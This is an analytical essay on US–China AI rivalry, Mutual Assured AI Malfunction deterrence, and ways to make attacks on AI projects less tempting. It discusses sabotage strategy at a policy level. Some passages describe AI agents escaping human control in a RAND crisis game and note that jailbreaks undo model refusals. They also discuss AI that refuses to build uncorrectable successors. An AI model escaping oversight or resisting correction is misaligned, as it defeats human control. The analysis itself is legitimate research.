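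*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games in which each country can sabotage the other. In the first game, which the countries play only once, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the competition more unstable.

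Repetition makes matters worse here, although it often helps rivals cooperate. A country that expects to meet its rival again has a reason to behave well, because the rival can punish it later. That reason disappears if a breakthrough might soon make punishment impossible. Suppose cooperation brings each country 3 per round, sabotaging a cooperative rival brings 5, and mutual sabotage brings 1. The threat of endless retaliation can keep both countries cooperating only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If a breakthrough would probably end the game first, each country does better to sabotage now. These payoffs are not Root's, but they show why a race might become more dangerous near its end.

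Root also finds that the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI could create conditions for cooperation. Both RAND models therefore suggest that governments will behave differently if they fear AGI itself as well as the country that builds it.

### What people do in simulated crises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulated crises in its "Day After" AGI series. A typical exercise lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen participants, whom RAND chooses for their careers, experience and knowledge. In the two scenarios described here, participants advise the American president during a two-stage AI crisis.

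*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then hear that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and wants government support.

Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, and how much the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. People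 who received the same reports recommended different policies, which supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on the power shift that leaders expect.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a game scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the United States suffers a huge cyberattack and cannot tell who is responsible. About a week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control. RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants. Their preferred responses varied widely, and were often incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. In a real crisis, a government that wrongly blamed China during that first week could start a conflict with it.

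Neither scenario can measure how likely an attack is. RAND's designers decided that the crisis would happen, and the participants knew that nobody would die if they made a mistake. They also played American officials, so the exercises reveal little about how Chinese leaders would respond. There were also few runs. Even if six groups out of six decided against an attack, the chance that another group would choose one could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Smith and colleagues present gaming more modestly, as a way to find out which factors matter in a problem that nobody fully understands.

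### Why Taiwan is the likeliest route to open war

A Chinese attack on American data centres, or an American attack on Chinese ones, would suddenly start a war between two countries with no shared border to dispute. They already have a quarrel over Taiwan, with armed forces nearby and plans for fighting, so AI rivalry would only have to worsen an existing danger to lead to war there.

If the risk of a war over Taiwan were 1 per cent a year, for example, and AI rivalry raised it by a third, the extra risk would be about one in 300 each year. A direct attack over AI would be as great a danger only if it were equally likely, which is hard to believe given the obstacles to stopping an AI programme by force.

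Besides giving China a reason to cut off American companies' chips, rivalry could make its leaders fear that American AI would soon help Taiwan's defenders find and sink an invasion fleet, and they might decide to act before then. If Washington believed that AI would decide the future balance of power, it might take greater risks to protect its chip supply. Either side might treat a minor incident as the start of a larger plan. But China's leaders might also choose to wait if they thought better technology would make an invasion easier.

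The first attacks in such a crisis might be cyberattacks. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a game in which a bipartisan group played the United States against an AI agent playing China. The agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set in summer 2027 and began with a military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. American intelligence then detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to mobilise its forces. Each side had to divide a limited number of tokens among ten possible areas of attack, including ports, airports and freight railways.

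The game started with a crisis over Taiwan, so it does not show that AI rivalry would cause one. But attacks on AI companies would be much easier to imagine in such a crisis than in peacetime. China would already be preparing to disrupt American networks, and adding a data centre to its targets would be a smaller decision than attacking one without warning.

### Why covert sabotage is more likely than open attack

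Sabotage changes two of Burdette and Demelash's variables in the attacker's favour. It has milder consequences for the attacker than an open attack, because it need not kill anyone and the victim may not know whom to blame. It might also reach targets that missiles could not, such as the training data or software that a company uses at several sites. The outcome of Root's first game also suggests that sabotage favours the attacker.

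States have used sabotage before. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme did not start a war, but the programme continued. A saboteur who spoiled one AI training run might gain a few weeks before the company found the fault and started again.

To delay a rival for long, a state would have to keep attacking, and each attack would add to the risk of discovery. If each operation delayed the rival by one month and had a 10 per cent chance of being traced, a one-year delay would take twelve operations, and the victim would have about a 72 per cent chance of tracing at least one. A government that chose sabotage because it seemed safer than war might therefore come close to war through a series of small attacks.

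A government that refrains from sabotage still faces this danger. A rival whose systems keep failing may suspect foreign agents even if the cause is a software error, a criminal gang or, as in the Robot Insurgency scenario, AI that nobody controls.

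## Would threatening to sabotage rival AI projects keep the peace?

If states are likely to sabotage a rival that seems about to dominate them, the threat of sabotage might deter states from seeking dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a deterrence strategy on this idea and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

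### How MAIM is meant to work

Suppose state B is close to building superintelligence. If B keeps control of it, state A may lose its independence, and if B loses control, both states may be destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that A would disable B's project before B could finish it, and that B would do the same to A. If both governments understand this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so neither should make one.

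A could start by having spies spoil B's training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres or their power supplies, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on this escalation ladder, so that each side can recognise a warning and back down before the next step. They also propose building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections and other forms of transparency would help A tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

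In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems develop their own successors without human help. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. They consider a recursion the most plausible way for a small lead to become a decisive one, and also a likely way to lose control of AI.

### A forecast and a recommendation

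MAIM is both a forecast of how states will behave and a recommendation that they build on this behaviour. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument published in TIME, Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to become the "default regime" as governments recognise the danger. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, urges policymakers to implement the strategy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper doesn't clearly separate the forecast from the recommendation.

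Oscar Delaney's later analysis for IAPS considers the case in which the United States leads in AI, and breaks the forecast into three steps. First, China would have to expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney thinks is 70 per cent likely. Second, China would have to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, which he puts at 60 per cent if the first step happens. Third, the United States would have to back down instead of risking a world war, which he also puts at 60 per cent if the first two happen. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three.

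That figure is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would be 39 per cent if each estimate were ten percentage points higher, and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower. The steps also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

Even a correct forecast of sabotage would not show that governments should encourage MAIM, since someone who expects sabotage might want to prevent it. Delaney points out that supporters and opponents of MAIM would give opposite advice about data centres. Supporters would put them in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see in and would not need to use missiles. Opponents would harden them, threaten severe retaliation, and try to convince China that the United States did not mean to crush it.

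The choice between these policies depends partly on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much safer AI would become if its developers had more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing because deterrence would slow both countries down, whereas a state in a race tries to speed itself up and slow its rival down.

### A line that both sides can recognise

For deterrence to work, B has to know what A will not tolerate, and A has to find out in time if B does it. B must also believe that A is able and willing to respond, and that the response would outweigh whatever B hoped to gain. B must also expect A to leave it alone if it complies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives training a model with advanced cyberattack skills as one example of a possible red line.

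B could approach any such line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, which had passed a quarter by August 2026, shows the difficulty. A foreign government would have had no reason to act if its line was full autonomy, and would have had to act based on a company's own ratings if its line was a quarter of the work.

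A developer may also cross a line by accident. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a model trained to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict how good a new model will be at a particular task, and they often make it more capable after its main training. So if A asked B to promise not to cross the line, B's engineers might not know how to keep that promise.

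Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. In Delaney's example, nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is more cautious than it would be if NATO never fired. Talks between rivals could make a vague line clearer over time. If talks failed, Hendrycks and Khoja say, B would learn from A's first mild attacks that it had gone too far.

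This is a good answer to the claim that vague threats never work, but the examples are easier cases than AI. NATO's airspace has a border, and a pilot knows when he has crossed it. Sending a message through mild attacks is also hard when the sabotage is secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can deter B even if B never learns who sabotaged it. The general risk of sabotage may deter B, but if B's engineers blame a failed training run on faulty software, B will not learn that it has crossed anyone's line.

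Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. His institute does not oppose the use of force in principle. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international ban on advanced AI. A can watch chip factories and data centres more easily than software, and an early line would give it more time to respond. But B would have more reason to resist an early line, because it would have to give up many peaceful uses of AI.

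### Finding out in time

When A watches B, it can raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of each. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new way of designing models that made far better use of them. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals.

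How serious the second mistake would be depends on how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. Abecassis fears that it could move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years, which they think would give rivals plenty of time. If A needed two months to notice a recursion, a month to check the evidence and another month to prepare an attack, it could stop a recursion that took a year but not one that took three months.

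Inspections would help, but A first has to get access. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that A could demand it by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because A needs access to know when to carry out the threat. A could threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, but B would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with espionage. They say most AI laboratories have such poor security that a capable state can already learn what it needs, and that formal verification could come later. Their argument would weaken as laboratories improved their security, which they have other reasons to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a narrow range of acceptable security, strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. A laboratory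 also cannot easily tell whether a foreign spy has come to check its progress or to steal its work.

A broader complaint is that poor information could cause a needless attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, which would exist without MAIM. They are right that A could panic with or without a doctrine. But a government may find it harder to ignore an ambiguous report if it has publicly promised to stop a certain kind of project.

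### Whether the threat is believable

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow B down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulated crises he has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither managed to stop the other.

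Cutting a data centre off from the grid might not shut it down either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent cases in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper is about American authorities trying to shut down an AI system on American soil, and a foreign saboteur would have less access.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest AI projects are easy targets. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that a state could not easily put them underground. Only a few companies can supply the best hardware, and a powerful state could interrupt those supplies for months or years. B could defend against all this, but only by spending time and money it could have used for research. On this view, the threat slows B's progress even if A never carries it out.

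The state making the threat must also be willing to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might reasonably decide to risk being dominated by a United States with superintelligence rather than risk nuclear war. An openly physical attack would be even more dangerous. According to Delaney, China does not seem to have long-range missiles that could hit the United States and that Americans would know were not nuclear. China may therefore have few options between a cyberattack and an attack that looks like the start of a nuclear war.

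The United States could make this problem worse for China by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney consider that policy risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear agreements. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, conceded that it was a plausible but destabilising way for a state to escape the arrangement. Such a threat would put the two countries in a game of chicken, in which each hopes that the other will swerve first. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks chicken already describes the AI race better than the steadier deterrence of the Cold War.

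Few people today regard training an AI model as an act of aggression, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change. They point out that few people in 1930 would have accepted the logic of MAD either. They argue that leaders will see sabotage as self-defence as they come to understand superintelligence, and that A could prove its resolve by escalating one step at a time. Attitudes might change in this way, but they would have to change in both countries. If A's leaders came to see sabotage as self-defence while B's still saw it as an unprovoked attack on a private company, B would be more likely to retaliate than to stop.

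Cyber sabotage may also become less useful as defences improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyber sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. Frelinger and Mueller recommend nearly the opposite, a strategy based on making AI infrastructure more resilient.

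### Why B would stop

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that even if B fully believed the threat, halting its programme would leave it about as badly off as being sabotaged, since it would lose the programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage from their paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 100 to B, and that B would be left with nothing if it gave up its project or A sabotaged it. B should carry on even if sabotage would probably succeed, because even a 5 per cent chance of building superintelligence is worth 5. A could change this by adding a punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such punishments, which would make a wider war more likely.

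A could also make it worthwhile for B to comply. If B could keep selling ordinary AI services, and A gave up its own bid for dominance, holding back might be worth 20 to B. B would then comply as long as sabotage was more than 80 per cent likely to succeed. But A's threat has to be more effective if B doesn't trust A to leave it alone. If B saw an even chance that A would sabotage it anyway, holding back would be worth only 10, and the threshold would rise to 90 per cent.

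Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. If China kept racing while sabotaging American projects, he thinks the United States would probably escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still be useful if B ignored it, because threats against an intelligence recursion could push B towards less dangerous methods and B would have to divert money from research to defence. They write that if B refused to negotiate and hardened its programme despite several warnings, A would have "ample confirmation" of B's hostile intentions. That inference is doubtful, because a government that feared sabotage would harden its data centres whether it wanted to dominate its rivals or only to protect its industry. This is another example of the security dilemma, and A would be most likely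 to misread B's defences when A was already considering an attack.

### Striking first instead of striking back

The most important difference between MAIM and MAD is when each side carries out its threat. Under MAD, state A promises to retaliate after state B attacks. A does not have to know what B intends or how B's latest weapons perform, as long as A's own weapons can survive a first strike.

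Uncertainty generally makes a nuclear attacker more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for how much a successful first strike must be worth to the attacker before it is tempted:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys A's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is B's loss from the attack itself. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If π is 90 per cent, the prize must be worth more than about 12. If π is 50 per cent, it must be worth more than 102, and if π is 10 per cent, more than 910. B therefore has less reason to strike when it is less sure that it can disarm A.

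MAIM requires A to act before B has harmed anyone, and probably before A has proof, so A must decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that A is watching 100 suspicious projects, of which ten are real bids for dominance:

| Evidence that A requires | Real bids attacked | Harmless projects attacked | Real bids missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 1 |
| Strong | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 4 |

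If A acts on weak evidence, two-thirds of its attacks hit harmless projects. If it requires strong evidence, it misses four of the ten real bids, any of which might be decisive. Better intelligence would reduce both kinds of error, but no threshold for evidence can remove both. A state with secure nuclear forces does not face this choice, because it can safely wait for certainty.

For this reason, RAND's Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his account, MAD kept the peace because neither superpower could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy. He and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with near-paranoia. One state might also attack another because it thought an attack on its own AI project was imminent, even if neither was near superintelligence.

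Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on acting first, and think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of MAD. They argue that MAIM does not depend on A's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, and that it only has to last for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. This answers some objections, including Wildeford and Delaney's concern that a victim might be unable to hit back. But it makes reliable evidence more important, since A has to judge B's project correctly before acting.

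The threat could also encourage B to hurry. Mazarr and his colleagues point out that if B reached superintelligence before A attacked, B could prevent the attack. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that in a winner-takes-all race each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival does. Hendrycks and colleagues want to remove that incentive by making sure every serious attempt fails, but it would return whenever B saw a good chance of finishing unnoticed.

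*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that nobody could retaliate against a state with AGI. The evidence on nuclear forces makes this doubtful, at least for countries with large and varied arsenals. If A's nuclear weapons would still protect it from a superintelligent B, A could wait and would have much less need to threaten sabotage. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest if superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence and A could tell early enough that this was about to happen.

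### What governments and Chinese writers have made of it

No government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM by late 2026. American policy points towards racing. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, contrasts MAIM with the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and with an executive order that November which drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project. But a government that is racing publicly could also be preparing sabotage in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and plan to disrupt it. If so, the lack of an official statement is weak evidence against their forecast.

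Chinese writers seem to have published little, if anything, about MAIM itself. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and that they do not see a moment of severe disadvantage approaching. A government that shared this view would have little reason to threaten attacks on American data centres, which counts against the first of Delaney's three steps, at least for now.

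Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI, though they may mean something broader by it than Western debates do, which concentrate on superintelligence. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes an essay in the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal that seems to include the preservation of human judgement and power. In September 2026 *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, called on Xi and Trump to agree on strict containment of AI models that improve themselves. That is close to the red line Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but the editorial called for the two governments to set it by treaty and did not mention sabotage.

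Wildeford and Delaney say MAD worked partly because of mutual understanding. But neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said which AI projects, or kinds of project, it would attack a rival to stop.

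## What can one state do to make an attack on it less tempting?

MAIM relies on the threat of attack to discourage bids for dominance. A state that leads in AI can also reduce its rivals' incentive to attack by making an attack look likely to fail, too harmful to the attacker, or unnecessary. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls these three approaches "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". He writes mainly about the United States and China, but any state (B) that leads in AI could use them with a rival (A) that fears it.

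### Making an attack fail

B can shoot down missiles, hide its laboratories, harden its data centres and keep enough spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries, to survive the loss of any one site. Each target needs its own kind of protection. Thick walls may protect a data centre from missiles but not from hackers, and neither walls nor software will protect an engineer from bribery or assassination.

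B has to pay for most of this before anyone attacks, and A can then look for whatever B failed to protect. Even good defences deter A only if an attempt costs it something. A missile raid is expensive, but if a cyberattack costs almost nothing, A may try one even with a tiny chance of success. In the United States, private companies own most of the facilities and may refuse to accept delays and extra costs to guard against a danger they doubt is real. Mueller recommends that teams of experts play the attacker and search for weak points, since the worst ones may not be obvious.

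In Mueller's label, "preempt" means that B destroys A's means of attack before A can use them. Between nuclear powers, this could start the war B was trying to avoid.

### Making an attack costly

If B cannot protect everything, it can threaten to retaliate. Threatening to bomb A's data centres if A bombs B's may not be enough. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might willingly lose its own data centres to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones, so B would have to threaten something A values more than its data centres.

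B's nuclear weapons make a large raid very dangerous for A, but A is unlikely to believe that B would use them over a spoiled training run. B can make a smaller threat more believable by announcing exactly what it will punish, though A then also learns how far it can safely go. Mueller also lists putting facilities near cities, so that a strike on them looks more likely to escalate, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting them away from cities to save lives.

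Threats of punishment are weakest against attacks that A can deny. Suppose B threatens to respond to an attack with 50 units of harm, but A sees only a 10 per cent chance that B will trace the attack. A then expects to suffer 5 units on average. If better investigation raised that chance to 60 per cent, A would expect to suffer 30, without B adding any weapons. Mueller considers this ability to identify attackers unequivocally desirable. Still, attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

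B also has to identify the attacker quickly. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven games in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Predd and colleagues report that protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart, and that players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond.

### Making peace more attractive

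A state that is considering an attack compares war with the peace it expects, as Japan did in 1941. B could make peace more attractive to A by sharing technology, setting up joint projects between their companies or being more open about its plans. Mueller thinks such rewards work best when A keeps receiving them for as long as it behaves well. If B gave them all at once, A would have no future rewards to lose by attacking.

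Reassurance takes a long time because a state's reputation changes slowly. Foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and they trust actions more than words. B will struggle to seem harmless while it races for AGI, but Mueller warns that slowing down might not change A's opinion much either.

He also advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. The American government has limited control over this, because technology companies make large claims to attract investors.

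### Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy for the United States called AGI Rideout. They want the country to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, without trying to slow anyone down. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, and the proposal draws on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Under the Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. The United States would also develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, which might otherwise tempt those rivals into aggression. In *AGI Rideout* (RAND, 2026), a podcast about the strategy, Mueller says that treating the competition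 as winner-takes-all draws attention away from how to stabilise it.

Counters could also reduce a state's own temptation to attack. In the worked example with a war cost of 1, A fought if it expected its chance of winning to fall by more than 6.7 percentage points. If A's counters halved the effect of B's new weapons, a fall of 12 points would become a fall of 6. A would then wait rather than fight, which would make B safer.

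Developing counters works only if A can do it as fast as B develops weapons, and if B does not mistake the counters for preparations to attack. Missiles that can destroy drone bases, for example, could be used for defence or attack. Resilience is less threatening, but it costs money and reduces efficiency. Jackson thinks the benefits could outweigh these drawbacks, because even a modest advantage in coping with accidents and misuse could compound over the years.

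RAND's Michael Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about foreign programmes and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part of the plan is resilience, which includes dispersing and hiding AI facilities, improving cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to run with damaged systems. Finally, the United States would keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

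Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, no single breakthrough would give one state complete dominance, and its rival would never face an obvious last chance to attack. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change leaders' calculations. A promise not to attack would then be much less reassuring, though dispersed facilities and the threat of retaliation would still discourage an attack.

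The plan is also harder for two states to follow than for one. Each would try to learn everything about the other's programme while hiding its own, and if both hid theirs successfully, neither would have the knowledge that is supposed to reassure it. The promise not to attack would need support from the other measures because, as in the first of Root's games, each state may choose sabotage even though both would gain by cooperating.

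### Why A might not believe a promise of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Under this strategy, the United States could still have powerful AI, but it would have to show that it would leave other states alone even if it could easily destroy them.

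They identify two obstacles. One is the power-shift problem, a version of the commitment problem. A penalty that would restrain B today might not do so once AI had made B far richer and stronger. The other is the type-shift problem. Game theorists use "type" for the characteristics of a state that others cannot observe, here how much it would want to trample its rivals. Even if B's present government is sincere, its successor may be more aggressive, or the same leaders may change their minds once dominance is within reach.

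### Four kinds of costly signal

B can easily say things that aren't true, so A will look for signals that require B to give something up. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of these costly signals, which differ in when B gives something up and whether its later behaviour affects how much.

| Signal | When B pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty |
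| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A research programme to make AI models obey rules about sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Years of further spending to keep new models within those rules |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Chips or money that a third party holds and B forfeits if it attacks |

In the model, B is either restrained or aggressive, and A does not know which. B sends a signal, and A then decides whether to attack. If A waits, B gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose war would do 20 units of harm to each state, and using the advantage against A would be worth 50 units to an aggressive B but nothing to a restrained one.

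A vow does not protect A if the penalty for breaking it is only 10, because an aggressive B would still gain 40 by breaking it. With a penalty of at least 50, neither type of B would dominate A, so A would not need to know which type it faced. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States would have less need of other countries' goodwill. A penalty of 50 would also fail to stop a later government that valued domination at 80.

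Sunk costs do not help in this model, because an aggressive B would copy any payment that a restrained B was willing to make. A restrained B would pay no more than 20 to prevent A's attack, whereas an aggressive B would pay up to 70, because it would avoid a war that costs it 20 and later gain 50 by trampling A. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

Reducible costs are more promising because they give B a material reason to keep its word. Suppose a third party held assets worth 60 to B, which B would forfeit if it attacked A. B would then lose more than it gained by attacking. This would not work if B got the assets back on a fixed date, because it could attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest that B keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. B could leave them there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if B attacked anyone.

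B might still try to recover the chips by force, though it would have to strike the host and A at the same time to stop the host from destroying them. The more B could gain from domination, the more chips the host would have to hold, and few governments would agree to put that much of their computing power beyond their control.

### Removing the option to attack

B could offer what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible for it. B might build only AI that lacked the necessary abilities, or AI that had them but refused to use them to threaten another state's survival, even if B's government ordered it to. If A were sure of the guarantee, it would not have to worry about what B's next government might want.

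No state can yet guarantee that its AI will refuse to design weapons. Users often get AI models to do things that the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The state would also have to prove that it had no secret models. Even AI that refused to design weapons might invent a material or an engine that the state's engineers could use in a weapon.

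The guarantee would also have to survive when AI helps to build its successors. To ensure this, each model could refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this could make it harder to correct a dangerous AI system, and that someone could use the same technique to lock in malicious goals.

A guarantee could apply to weapons too. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. It would reassure A only if such weapons made up a large part of B's arsenal and neither state could fool their sensors. A missile that disabled itself over A's territory would be simpler, because it would only need to track its own location. Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would cut the power to B's main military data centres if it detected that B had struck first, but a false alarm could cripple B. They think the United States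 is very unlikely to accept constraints this severe today.

### Measures a government could begin now

More modest measures could still make it harder for a future leader to abandon restraint. Developers write model specifications, documents that set out how they want their AI models to behave. A government could press them to add a clause on respecting other countries' sovereignty, a commitment the United States has already made in the UN Charter. Even if someone could get round the clause, it would show that the country still valued the principle.

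Rules for the government's own use of AI could support the clause. Patell and Guest suggest that officials change the specifications only through a public process, that auditors check whether anyone has removed the safeguards, and that as few people as possible have access to models without them.

They also want Congress to have more control over the use of force. American presidents have often ordered limited strikes without its approval. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the legal limit of 60 days did not apply. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force would help, but it would need to be worded to cover attacks by AI systems. A 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by AI systems,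 which could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

Congressional oversight of covert action also has a gap. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice of an operation to eight members of Congress, and Patell and Guest point out that the exceptions could keep the rest uninformed indefinitely. They propose firm deadlines for reporting, and would let more members learn about the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes if the weapons came from AI. However, a public rule about such weapons could backfire by leading rivals to think the weapons were nearly ready.

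Most of these measures bind the government, but private companies are building the most advanced American AI. Patell and Guest reply that the government can buy what companies build, and that rivals may not distinguish between the government and the companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

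These measures would not stop a president who had overwhelming power and was willing to ignore the law, but they would increase the number of people who had to cooperate and the chance that someone objected in time.

### Why a certain lead is the hardest case

How much reassurance A needs depends on how sure it is that B will be able to dominate it. In Patell and Guest's model, A refrains from attacking only if

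p ≤ c / V,

where p is the chance that B will trample it, c is the cost of war to A, and V is what A would lose if B trampled it. If c is 20 and V is 100, A waits as long as p is no more than 20 per cent.

B can trample A only if a decisive advantage is possible, B gets it, and B chooses to use it. If A is certain of the first two, B has to convince A that the chance of B using the advantage is at most 20 per cent. If A thinks the advantage has only an even chance of being possible, and that B would then have an even chance of getting it, A will wait even if it is 80 per cent sure that B would use it. Weak measures, such as a clause in a model specification, could be enough to lower A's estimate of the chance that B would use it from 90 per cent to 80.

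A may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case B's promise only has to last until then. But if B's progress convinces A that a decisive advantage is possible and close, promises that once satisfied A will no longer be enough. B would then have to offer more reassurance just as its growing power made its promises harder to believe.

### Secrecy against openness

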